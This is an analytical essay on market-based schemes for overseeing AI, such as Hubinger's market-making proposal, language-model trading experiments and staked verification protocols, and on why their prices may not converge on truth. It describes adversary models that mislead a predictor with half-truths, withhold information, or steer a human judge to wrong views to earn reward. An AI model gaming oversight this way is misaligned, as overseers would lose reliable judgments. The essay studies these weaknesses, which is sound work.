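# Why market-based AI oversight schemes may fail to converge on truth

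## How betting is supposed to correct an error

An oversight market rewards AI systems for trading, betting or moving a posted probability, and its operators use the resulting price as a judgment when they supervise AI. The price might represent the probability that a proof is sound, or that a program has no hidden flaw. The idea comes from financial markets, where anyone who notices a wrong price can profit by trading against it, and the trading pushes the price towards the right value. Economists have studied for decades when this fails. They use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs, risks and constraints that stop informed traders from removing a price error they can see.

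### Judging a system that knows more than the judge

People already struggle to keep up with the volume and complexity of what AI models produce, as *LLM Wardens* (2026) notes, especially where the model is more capable than the person checking it. Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. In one such method, debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. In consultancy, which is simpler, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

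Having a rival with a reason to expose an error seems to help correct it. A market lets anyone act as that rival and pays more for exposing a bigger error. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists debate and "market making", which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, among the methods for scalable oversight.

### A contract that pays 1 if a claim is true

The basic instrument is a contract that pays 1 (a dollar, a point, a unit of training reward) if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Settlement is the event that determines the payout. Someone who gives the claim a 70% chance values the contract at 0.70, and so expects to gain on average by buying below that price or selling above it. Observers therefore read a price of 0.70 as a probability of 70%.

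*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) shows that the market price can be a loose guide even to the traders' average belief. Suppose traders with equal budgets care only about expected profit and bet everything they have on contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. At a price of one third of a dollar, a buyer gets three contracts per dollar. A seller risks two thirds of a dollar on each contract, so a dollar covers only one and a half. The market therefore balances when sellers outnumber buyers two to one, which means that two thirds of the traders hold beliefs below the price. How far each belief is from the price doesn't affect this balance, so the mean belief could be anywhere between about 0.11 and 0.56.

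Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that cautious traders, who bet more the further the price is from their belief, keep the price much closer to the mean belief. In their simplest model, the price equals the mean belief if wealth and belief are unrelated, and the wealth-weighted mean if they are related. Under other common degrees of caution, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within one percentage point of the mean belief.

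The price can therefore still serve as a summary of opinion, but an overseer wants the probability that the available evidence supports. The gap between that probability and the price is the price error. The gap can close if accurate traders grow rich and so gain more influence over the price, and real markets have a good record. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on US presidential elections and prices came closer to the result than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. It also cites markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. But votes and sales can be counted, so these markets have a ground truth, a correct answer that somebody establishes independently of the traders and the price. An oversight market will often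 lack one and have only a judge, a human or a model whose verdict settles the bet.

### Arbitrage, in the textbook and outside it

Arbitrage is trading against a price error to profit when the price returns to the correct value. In the textbook case, a trader buys something where it is cheap and simultaneously sells the same thing where it is expensive. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) write in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that textbook arbitrage "requires no capital and entails no risk". Their example is a pair of futures contracts on German government bonds, which they treat as identical for the sake of argument. One sells for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. The arbitrageur buys the first and sells the second, and is then unaffected by changes in German bond prices because the two positions cancel. If both prices move to 242,500, each exchange pays out 2,500 marks.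 Even this trade ties up 6,500 marks in deposits, and the prices may move further apart before they meet. Shleifer and Vishny build their model on this second problem.

Riskless arbitrage makes prices consistent with each other. If a claim's Yes contract sold for 0.45 and its No contract for 0.50, anyone could buy both for 0.95 and collect 1 for certain, and traders would keep buying until the two prices summed to 1. This does not establish whether Yes should cost 0.45 or 0.90. A trader who buys Yes at 0.50 because the evidence supports 0.90 has no identical contract to sell elsewhere, and even if 0.90 is right, will lose the whole 0.50 one time in ten. Finance calls this risk arbitrage. An oversight market mostly needs this kind, which requires capital and carries risk, while textbook arbitrage does neither.

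### The automated market maker

A trader also needs someone to take the other side of the trade, and on an obscure question there may be hardly anyone. Chen and Pennock (2012) point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that traders then have a reason to keep quiet, since an open offer reveals what they know and will probably find no taker. Rational traders also treat another person's willingness to bet as a warning that he may know something they don't. A sponsor can get round both problems by funding an automated market maker, a program that always posts a price at which others may trade. The program loses a little money on average, which is what the sponsor pays for the information.

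The standard design is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic rule pays b times the natural logarithm of that probability, plus a constant, so a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. Hanson turned this into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast if they pay the score of the old forecast and collect the score of their own. Someone who moves the probability of an outcome from p to p′ therefore earns b ln(p′/p) if that outcome occurs, which is a loss if they lowered the probability.

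Chen and Pennock show that the same rule can work as a shop that sells contracts. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the number of contracts that traders hold on each of n outcomes. The market maker keeps track of one quantity, the cost function:

C = b ln(e^(s₁/b) + … + e^(sₙ/b))

A trade costs the amount by which it raises C. The current price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises as sᵢ grows:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/b) / (e^(s₁/b) + … + e^(sₙ/b))

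These prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the riskless trade described in the previous section never arises within a single market. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means a trader must buy more contracts to move the price by a given amount. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) sets b at 100 for a market of ten language-model traders, which is a convenient value for worked examples.

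Because each trader pays off the one before, the payments in between cancel, and the sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and final prices. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) gives this loss as b ln(final price / opening price), using the prices of the outcome that occurred. If all n outcomes open at 1/n, the loss is largest when the true outcome's final price is 1, so it cannot exceed b ln n. With b = 100 and two outcomes, the maximum loss is 69.3, however many traders take part.

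Now take a trader who believes that a claim has probability q and finds the price at p. Moving the price to q earns b ln(q/p) if the claim is true and b ln((1−q)/(1−p)) if it is false. Weighted by the trader's own belief, the expected profit is:

b × [q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. It is the average, weighted by the probabilities in q, of the logarithm of the ratio of q's probability for an outcome to p's. It measures how much worse someone who believes q expects p to score as a forecast than q. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) notes that the divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two are equal, and can change if they are swapped. If the trader stops at some other price r, the expected profit falls by b times the divergence of q from r, so a trader who considers only the profit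 on this trade moves the price exactly to q.

Another way to see what the sponsor is buying is to average the payment over everything a trader might have learned. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) shows that this average equals the amount by which the trader's information reduces uncertainty about the outcome, given what is already public, so a trader who only repeats what the price already contains earns nothing.

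### One error, from discovery to settlement

Suppose the claim is that a program contains no flaw that would let an outsider read its database. The price of Yes is 0.50 and b is 100. One AI trader has worked through the code and found evidence that supports a probability of 0.90.

The trader buys Yes. The first contracts cost little more than 0.50, and each further one costs slightly more. After 219.7 contracts, the price is 0.90 and the trader has spent 160.9, or about 0.73 per contract. It stops there because the next contract would cost more than it thinks the contract is worth. If the program is safe, settlement pays 219.7 and the trader makes a profit of 58.8. If somebody finds a flaw, the trader loses the 160.9. Since the trader puts the chance that the program is safe at 90%, its expected profit is 36.8, which is 100 times the divergence of 0.90 from 0.50. If the price had started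 at 0.85, the expected profit would have been only 1.1.

The overseer has meanwhile learned something without reading a line of code, and learned it when the trade went through, perhaps long before settlement. Much had to go right, however. The argument that betting corrects errors rests on seven premises:

1. Finding the error pays. The 36.8 has to exceed what it cost the trader to examine the code.
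2. A trade against the error exists. Somebody has opened a market on this very claim, and traders can take the side that the evidence favours.
3. The informed trader has enough stake, meaning whatever it can lose: money, points, training reward or influence over the price. A trader with 100 to spend could not have carried the price to 0.90.
4. The trader survives losses before settlement. Others may drive the price down to 0.30 first, and the trader must still be holding its contracts when they pay.
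5. Waiting is worthwhile. The 160.9 stays tied up until settlement and could have earned something elsewhere.
6. The other traders do not share the error. If nine other models have misread the same function in the same way, they will take 0.90 for the mistake and sell.
7. Settlement follows the truth. If a judge is going to rule the program unsafe whatever the code does, the profitable bet is on the ruling.

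If any of the first five fails, the error tends to remain. A failure of the sixth or seventh is worse, because traders seeking profit can then push a correct price away from the truth.

### A price that has stopped moving

Hanson describes a market as in equilibrium once nobody wants to change the estimate until new information arrives. This definition does not require the estimate to be true. A price also stops moving when the one trader who knows better has run out of money, and the two cases look the same to the overseer.

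The price can settle at the wrong value even when every trader is rational and solvent. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the claim is that exactly one of the coins shows heads. Neither can learn anything about the claim from their own coin alone, so both put its probability at 0.50 and have no reason to trade, although together they know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus. They also prove that it cannot happen when the traders' pieces of information are independent given the outcome, as with several noisy measurements of the same thing. In that case, if none of the n traders holds information worth more than some small amount ε, all the information still missing from the price is worth at most nε. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) establishes a similar guarantee under a condition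 called rectangle substitutes. "Accuracy" in these theorems means agreement with the traders' pooled evidence, which may itself be misleading.

Language-model traders can get stuck even where theory rules this out. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 markets under the logarithmic rule with three models trading in turn. In the hardest version, the contract paid if exactly two of three signals were Yes, each trader saw two of the signals, and all three were Yes. The first trader sees two Yes signals and can only set the price at 0.50, and so can the second. The third should then consider what the second would have done if the signal hidden from the third were No. The second would have seen one Yes and one No, known from the first trader's 0.50 that the first had not seen two No signals, and raised the price to 1. Because the second left the price at 0.50,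 the third should conclude that all three signals are Yes and the contract is worthless. In the median market of this kind, the final price gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.50, against almost 1 in the two easiest versions. When Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, results improved in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, though more of the hardest version's failures ended near 0.50 and fewer in confident error.

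## The proposals and what they use as stake and settlement

The trader in the previous section bought contracts and could lose everything it paid for them. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a way of training a model to answer questions. It involves no contracts or money, and its single trader receives only training reward.

### A predictor, an adversary and a human

The scheme needs two models and a human, H. The first model, M, predicts what H will think about a question once the procedure is over. The second model, the adversary, writes text meant to change M's prediction. For a yes-or-no question, a training run has four steps:

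1. M states the probability that H will finally answer yes.
2. The adversary, which can also put questions to M, writes a string of text that should move M's prediction as far as possible.
3. The string joins the transcript and M predicts again. The loop repeats until the predictions stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed.
4. H reads the transcript and gives a final probability.

Each model is trained to minimize a number called its loss. M's loss at a given step is large if its prediction was a poor forecast of H's final probability. The adversary's loss is small if M's next prediction is far from its current one, in either direction. After training, the developers discard the adversary and deploy M, which should by then immediately predict what H would conclude after seeing all the relevant information.

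Suppose M starts at 0.50 on the earlier claim that a program has no flaw that would let an outsider read its database. The adversary points to a function that builds database queries from whatever the user types, a well-known vulnerability, and M drops to 0.10. In the next round, the adversary points out that an earlier function removes every dangerous character, and M rises to 0.85. Nothing else moves M, and H reads both arguments and answers 0.85. If the adversary's reward is the distance M moves, it receives 0.40 and then 0.75. M takes a loss on its first two predictions, and over many such runs it should learn to start near 0.85.

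The scheme settles M's predictions against H's answer and the adversary's arguments against M's next prediction, without comparing either with the truth. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who pushes the price the wrong way loses money at settlement, but an adversary that misleads M for one round keeps that round's reward whatever happens later. The scheme relies on later rounds to deal with this. Hubinger suggests attaching to each string a snapshot of the adversary that wrote it, so that the next round's adversary can question the snapshot and look for contradictions. Exposing a lie should move M's prediction a long way back and so earn a large reward. M should then learn to ignore lies of that kind, and the adversary would no longer earn a reward for them.

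The loop can also handle open questions if M gives a probability distribution over all the answers H might write. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) generalizes the loop beyond yes-or-no forecasts in a different way.

### The market analogy

Hubinger arrived at the scheme by imagining a trader who can change the probability of the event being traded. Her budget is too small to move the contract's price, p. If she can raise the event's probability to q, she buys Yes. Each dollar buys 1/p contracts, now worth q each, so her expected profit per dollar is q/p − 1. If she can lower the probability to q, she buys No, and her expected profit per dollar is (1−q)/(1−p) − 1. Both profits grow with the distance between q and p, but at different rates. At a price of 0.80, she expects to earn 12.5 cents per dollar by raising the probability to 0.90 and 50 cents by lowering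 it to 0.70.

A stable price in a market full of such traders should already reflect everything they could do, even if they haven't done it yet. If the event is H answering yes and the traders' actions are arguments, the stable price is a forecast of what H would believe after hearing every argument on either side. M is the market maker and the adversary is the trader.

This differs from arbitrage. The trader in the previous section found evidence about a program that was either safe or not, regardless of what anyone said about it, whereas Hubinger's trader profits by changing H's opinion, which determines the contract's payout. In an ordinary prediction market that would be sabotage, as when someone bets that a factory will miss its deadline and then cuts the power. The price becomes more accurate in a sense, but only because the trader caused the outcome. Hubinger can welcome the manipulation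 because it consists of arguments, and an opinion that has survived every argument seems worth having. Its value depends on true arguments moving H further than false ones, which trading cannot ensure.

### Why the adversary has to be short-sighted

Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each tries to reduce only its loss on the current step. This requirement addresses a problem with Katja Grace's earlier idea for buying the truth from a liar, which was to pay him whenever his information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this was untenable, because a far-sighted liar would split his information into ever smaller pieces to collect the most money. A far-sighted adversary could feed M information in the same way. A myopic adversary has no reason to save anything for later, so it should release at once everything that pushes M in its chosen direction.

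Paying for movement creates this problem. In the example above, the adversary earned 1.15 for moving M from 0.50 to 0.10 and then to 0.85, while moving it straight to 0.85 would have earned 0.35. Under Hanson's rule, the detour adds nothing. If the claim is true, the first leg pays b ln(0.10/0.50), which is a loss, and the second pays b ln(0.85/0.10). Together they pay b ln(0.85/0.50), the same as the direct move.

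Myopia doesn't prevent the detour either. The suspicious function alone moves M by 0.40, while the whole story moves it by only 0.35, so a short-sighted adversary starts with the half-truth. But it then has a strong incentive to supply the other half in the next round, whereas a far-sighted adversary might withhold that half or reveal it to M gradually.

M must also be myopic, because its predictions can influence the answer it is meant to predict. Hubinger expects this myopia to be easier to enforce than the kind debate requires, because an inspector only has to detect whether a model plans across steps at all. In debate, the inspector must establish that the planning stops at the end of each debate. Hubinger proposes that M itself help with the inspection, but told a commenter that whether such checks would work was "still pretty unknown".

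### A belief that no longer changes may still be wrong

One commenter on the post credits another, Ofer, with the objection that a human who no longer changes their mind may still have the wrong answer. A comment further down gives an extreme case, in which the adversary's first string persuades H to adopt a view as far as possible from M's prediction and to read nothing afterwards. M's later predictions then all match H's final answer, and the adversary earns the largest reward possible in the first round, so the run looks successful by every measure in the training procedure.

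Hubinger concedes a milder version of the problem, in which some false arguments are "just more convincing to the human" than any correct one, even after the human has heard every possible counterargument. He thinks the result is probably still better than in debate, which explores only two positions, but he doesn't believe this very strongly.

Another commenter asked about questions that take longer to think through than any in M's training, such as whether liberal democracy is a good idea, if asked of an educated person in 1690. After a fixed number of rounds, that person's answer would mostly reflect their starting beliefs, and M would learn to predict those. Hubinger wants to run the loop until the predictions converge, which avoids this problem during training. He could not say what M would do in deployment on a question where people converge more slowly than on any in its training.

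The loop may also fail to converge on the truth because the adversary stops earning once M's predictions converge. If M predicts H's final view perfectly from the start, no string can move that prediction. An adversary can prevent this by being unpredictable, as a commenter showed with a row of coins. M and the adversary have access to all the coins, but H sees only those that the adversary reveals, one per round, and assumes that half of the rest are heads. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 700 of them heads, and ten rounds. If the adversary picks coins at random, H will see about seven heads and answer about 502. M's best prediction is therefore 502 rather than 700, because its task is to predict H's answer. Since M can't predict which coin comes next, each reveal moves its prediction by a fraction of a coin, and the adversary keeps earning.

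Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in his sense, because it accounts for how its own behavior has shaped M's predictions, while a properly myopic adversary would treat M as fixed. Neither he nor the commenter had run the experiment, but the commenter doubted that training would ever produce a properly myopic adversary, even with unlimited data. He also pointed out that debate is a zero-sum game, and he thought one could prove that models trained against each other in such a game reach the equilibrium.

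Another exchange concerned arguments too long for H to check. Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time and the question is the sum of a long list. Hubinger proposes letting the adversary quote M's predictions for the two halves of the list, so that H has to check only the final addition. If M is right about short lists, the adversary can correct any error about longer ones, and the same reasoning then applies to even longer lists. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he develops this into a proof that a version of market making can correctly answer any question that a computer can decide in principle. Similar proofs exist for debate. The market-making proof assumes that M is optimal and does not show that training would make it so. Hubinger also notes in the same work that the adversary, whose presence rules out wrong answers, receives no reward at that optimum.

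Outside arithmetic, it is often unclear which of two questions is simpler, so predictions can support each other in a circle. In the commenter's example, a model uses 2 + 5 = 8 to justify 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. Both are false but consistent with each other, so a trader looking for inconsistent prices would find nothing to exploit. The commenter acknowledged that in practice some other argument might always break the circle.

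### Running the loop with existing models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) is a notebook that implements a toy version of the market-making loop for a course on AI alignment. It showed that open-weight language models could play the roles in the loop. The notebook leaves out the training steps, so the adversary gets no reward, and Holmes did not evaluate whether the method works.

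*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) also involves no training, but it does measure accuracy. A single language model acts as both market maker and trader. The market maker gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader reads these and writes one sentence to raise or lower the probability as much as it can, with instructions not to make up information. The market maker then judges again after reading the trader's arguments. The run ends after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other. No human takes part, so the market maker's probability is its own estimate, whereas Hubinger's M would predict the human H's.

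The experiment tested sixteen models from three families on five sets of questions. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, Scruples has moral dilemmas from online forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday reasoning. The other two come from the ETHICS collection and cover basic moral intuitions (Commonsense) and fairness (Justice). The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first judgment to the last, in percentage points.

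| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

The averages are mostly positive but depend on a few large gains. Llama's average gain of five points on TruthfulQA comes largely from its 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 16.96, while the other three averaged about one point. Three mid-sized Qwen models gained between 18 and 20 points on ETHICS Justice, while the largest Qwen model gained 0.44. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each got worse on four of the five sets, and GPT-4.1 got worse on two. The largest loss was 3.46 points,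 by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ETHICS Commonsense.

Gho and colleagues see a pattern in which mid-sized models gain most, because small ones can't follow the argument and large ones have less room to improve. The largest Qwen model doesn't fit, since it gained 13.01 points on Scruples, more than any other model. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for oversight, because the hardest cases involve the most capable models.

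The comparison with the first judgment also does not show what the trader contributed. A model that gets up to nine more chances to reconsider might improve without anyone arguing, and Gho and colleagues report no run without a trader. They report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although in some configurations debate improved more over its own starting point.

The experiment lacks most parts of a market. The trader has no budget, receives no reward and loses nothing if it is wrong. It argues because the prompt tells it to. One of the published prompts asks whether it was morally wrong to use dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes. The market maker has correctly put the probability at 0, and the trader must move it as much as possible. Since the probability can only go up, the trader has to argue for the wrong answer. Whether the market maker accepts that answer depends on how well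 it resists the argument, and it is the same model as the trader.

The stopping rule loosely tests whether the probability is stable. A market maker that reports 0.02 three times in a row for a true claim has reached equilibrium under this rule. So has one that reports 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, though its estimate is rising steadily and might have reached 0.90. A run of 0.42, 0.58 and 0.45 also passes, even though it crosses 0.5 twice.

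Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both parties acted in good faith, and that a trader with a reason to move the price might deceive. They also acknowledge that they always paired a model with itself and used only binary questions with known answers. They used those answers to grade the results afterwards, and no participant's payoff depended on them.

If an AI is assumed to act in good faith, high accuracy may not show that the oversight works. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI tells it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so the credulous judge would score very well without providing any oversight. They propose measuring how much better an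 AI does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge gives a truthful AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer 0.6, the advantage of honesty is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list market making among the methods for scalable oversight but test only debate, consultancy and some simpler baselines. With 100 problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer without hearing the AI. An equivalent test of Hubinger's market-making loop would compare what an adversary earns with true arguments and with false ones. A trader instructed not to make things up can't supply the false arguments.

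### Schemes with something to lose

Several newer designs put a stake at risk, though few have AI systems trading at a price. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes the closest, AITRAP, a society of language-model agents. The agents earn rewards for exploring six problem domains by adding entries to a public record that nobody can alter afterwards. An agent may also register a claim that some regularity will hold in future data, which other agents can challenge under fixed rules, with value at stake. AITRAP was not built to supervise AI, but it gives agents funds of their own, which Hubinger's scheme does not. It also has a progressive tax on rewards, which presumably slows accurate agents' gains in wealth and influence.

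*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes Operator, a system for checking the results of arbitrary tasks. Whoever submits a result puts up collateral, anyone may challenge it, and a dispute can go through repeated rounds of adjudication. The system is meant to make anyone who submits or defends a wrong result lose money. The paper also predicts that as language models improve, the cost of showing a result to be false will fall towards zero and the chance of detecting an error will approach one. This amounts to predicting that the first of the seven premises, that finding errors pays, will come to hold as models improve.

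*TRUST* (2025) has auditors vote on segments of a language model's reasoning. A correct vote earns a reward R. An incorrect one may cost a penalty P, and the probability of paying it depends on the auditor's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises or falls with each vote:

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r)

An auditor who errs at a rate ε therefore expects to earn (1 − ε)R − εPp per segment. Suppose R is 1, P is 10, the auditor errs one time in ten, and p ranges from 0.1 for a perfect reputation to 0.9 for a reputation of zero. The auditor then expects to earn 0.8 per segment with a perfect reputation and nothing with a reputation of zero, so an early run of bad luck can make honest auditing unprofitable. An auditor also can't express greater confidence by staking more, since the penalty is the same for every vote. The analysis covers only human auditors, leaving out computer programs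 and language models on the grounds that their votes are verifiable and so always correct, which an overseer of AI cannot assume.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) addresses the problem that a price shows what the crowd believes but not why. Participants bet on which of several language models is better and submit test questions as evidence. The market maker uses the logarithmic rule. The submitted questions can also decide the winner, with a language model as judge and further stakes where needed to keep the judging honest. The proposal does not specify that the traders are AI systems. An overseer would get the reasons along with the price, but traders who supply the questions have some influence over the outcome of their own bets.

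Among purely theoretical schemes, logical induction, which prices mathematical statements through bets among computer programs, also limits what each trader can lose.

### Stake, settlement and the seven premises

Hubinger's scheme and the version of it that Gho and colleagues tested each have one trader with no budget, and the tested version has no reward either. The trader can't run out of money or have capital tied up in either scheme, so the financial constraints in premises 3 to 5 apply only where something else has the same effect.

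In Hubinger's loop, the length of a string and the number of rounds limit how far the adversary can move M's prediction, much as a budget limits a trade. Training may also reproduce the effect of a trader's early losses. If the adversary makes a true argument that doesn't yet change M's prediction, it gets no reward. Training may then weaken its tendency to make such arguments before M has learned from H's verdicts to respond to them. The adversary has no equivalent of a trader's wait for settlement, because it is rewarded as soon as M makes its next prediction.

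Each row of the table lists the premises whose failure could leave an error uncorrected or create a new one. In brief, the premises are that (1) finding the error is profitable, (2) a trade is available, (3) traders have enough stake, (4) they can survive early losses, (5) waiting is worthwhile, (6) traders do not share the error, and (7) settlement is truthful. The first row is the market with an automated market maker from the previous section.

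| Scheme | Who trades | What they stake | When it settles | Who or what settles it | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market under Hanson's rule | Any number of AI systems | Money or points | When someone rules on the claim | Ground truth or a judge | 1–7 |
| *AI safety via market making* | One adversary, against M | No purse, only training reward | Adversary: at M's next prediction. M: at the end of the run | Adversary: M. M: the human H | 1, 2, 6, 7; 3 and 4 by analogy |
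| Gho and colleagues | One model, against itself | Nothing | No payout; the run stops when the probability is stable or after ten judgments | Nobody; the model's last judgment stands | 2, 6, 7; 3 by analogy |
| AITRAP | Language-model agents that make or challenge claims | Value held in the system | When the future data arrive | The data, under fixed rules | 1–3, 5–7 |
| Operator | Whoever submits a result, and any challenger | Collateral | When the challenge and any further rounds end | Adjudicators | 1–3, 5–7 |
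| *TRUST* | Auditors: humans, programs and language models | For human auditors, a penalty and reputation | After each segment | A finding that the vote was correct or incorrect | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 |
| *Evidence Markets* | Bettors, not necessarily AI | Bets, with further stakes on the judging | When the event occurs or the submitted questions decide | The event, or the questions and a language-model judge | 1–7 |

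## Errors that cost more to find than they pay

The trader in the running example could expect to earn 36.8 by correcting the price. If reading the code costs 50, a trader that cares only about profit won't read it, so the price stays at 0.50 even though anyone could examine the evidence that would correct it. In that case, the first of the seven premises, that finding an error is profitable, is false.

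### Why prices cannot reflect everything

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that some errors of this kind must remain wherever information costs something. If prices already reflected everything anyone could learn, nobody could profit from learning it, so nobody would pay to, and the information would never reach the price. Markets settle instead at what they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices stay wrong by just enough for traders to recover the cost of the information they use to correct them.

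Their model has a safe asset and a risky one that pays θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay can try to work out θ from the price, since informed traders bid the price up when θ is high. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, and these traders can't see it, so a high price might reflect a high θ or just a small supply. As more traders buy the information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of having it shrinks. Traders stop buying once the informed, after paying c, are no better off than the uninformed.

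At that point, the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals is:

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

The parameter a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and ac is 0.1, the price reveals 78% of the variation. Halving the cost c raises this to 89%. If ac is above about 0.35, nobody buys the information and the price reveals none of it.

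The amount of random supply doesn't appear in the formula. More of it makes the price less informative, but this makes the information more valuable, so more traders buy it and the two effects cancel. With no randomness, the market has no equilibrium. The price would reveal any information that one trader bought to everyone else for free, so nobody would buy it. But if nobody bought it, someone could profit by being the first.

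Grossman and Stiglitz could derive these results only for a particular kind of risk aversion and for normally distributed quantities. But the basic argument applies whenever a search costs money and the resulting trade reveals what the searcher learned.

### What the sponsor has to pay

In Grossman and Stiglitz's market, informed traders earn their return by trading with uninformed ones. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor can pay for the search through the automated market maker. The expected profit of 36.8 is about 0.37b, so the error remains if finding it costs more. To make a search costing 500 worthwhile, the sponsor needs a b of about 1,360 and must accept a possible loss of 942. The sponsor also has to choose b before anyone knows what the search will cost.

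A trader has to decide whether to search before knowing what the search will find. Suppose the price is the correct probability given public information, and a full check would show for certain whether the program is safe. The table gives the expected profit from such a check, averaged over both possible results, and the value of b at which that profit would cover a cost of 50.

| Price of "the program is safe" | Expected profit from a full check, b = 100 | b needed to cover a cost of 50 |
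|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.3 | 72 |
| 0.90 | 32.5 | 154 |
| 0.99 | 5.6 | 893 |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 6,323 |

A trader who finds a flaw at a price of 0.99 earns 460, but 99 searches in 100 find nothing and earn 1 each. This is awkward for oversight, because the worry is often a rare flaw in a system that usually works. The formula also ignores how much harm the flaw would do. At the same price and the same b, a trader earns no more for finding a backdoor than for finding a harmless bug, so the sponsor would have to set a higher b for the claims that matter most.

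### Logical errors on Polymarket

Researchers find it hard to measure how many such errors survive in real markets because they rarely know the correct price. They can detect logical errors without knowing it. If one contract pays when a basketball team wins and another pays when it wins by more than five points, the second should never cost more than the first. Suppose the first costs 0.60 and the second costs 0.65, so a contract against the second costs 0.35. A trader can buy the first contract and the contract against the second for a total of 0.95. At least one will pay 1, and both will if the team wins by five points or fewer.

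Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for trades of this kind on Polymarket, a prediction market that records trades on a blockchain. They estimated that in the year to April 2025, traders made about $40 million from inconsistencies within single markets and between related ones. Correcting prices can therefore pay well, but the estimate leaves out errors that nobody exploited.

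Finding related markets was hard because comparing every combination of outcomes in two markets with n and m outcomes takes on the order of 2^(n+m) comparisons. Saguillo and colleagues narrowed the search to markets on similar topics at similar times and used a language model to identify the logical links. They also note that these trades carry some risk, because the trader may complete one purchase but not the other.

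*Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates what a more thorough search could have earned. It lists the logically possible combinations of payouts and proves that a riskless profit exists whenever the prices are not a weighted average of those combinations. In the basketball example, the win and the big win can pay (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1), and no weighted average of these gives (0.60, 0.65). The study recovered 1.9 million logical relations across more than 255,000 contracts from the contracts' descriptions and rules. It then replayed Polymarket's past offers to simulate a trader who took every opportunity in full and reinvested the proceeds whenever contracts settled.

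The simulated trader earned a riskless 3.5% a week after spreads and fees, which would multiply its money about sixfold in a year. No real trader could count on this return, because the simulation assumes that the trader gets every displayed offer, and its listed deductions leave out the cost of finding the relations. But the opportunities lasted longer, and fewer traders took them, where relations were harder to discover and trades harder to execute. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument predicts this pattern, although the finding combines the two difficulties and so can't show how much discovery matters by itself.

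Such gaps also occur outside Polymarket. *Designing a Combinatorial Financial Options Market* (2021) cites work by Rothschild and Pennock that found persistent gaps between related contracts on different exchanges. Finding a gap does not guarantee that traders will correct it, since a platform's rules may let them convert contracts in only one direction. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines this restriction.

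### Where errors last only seconds

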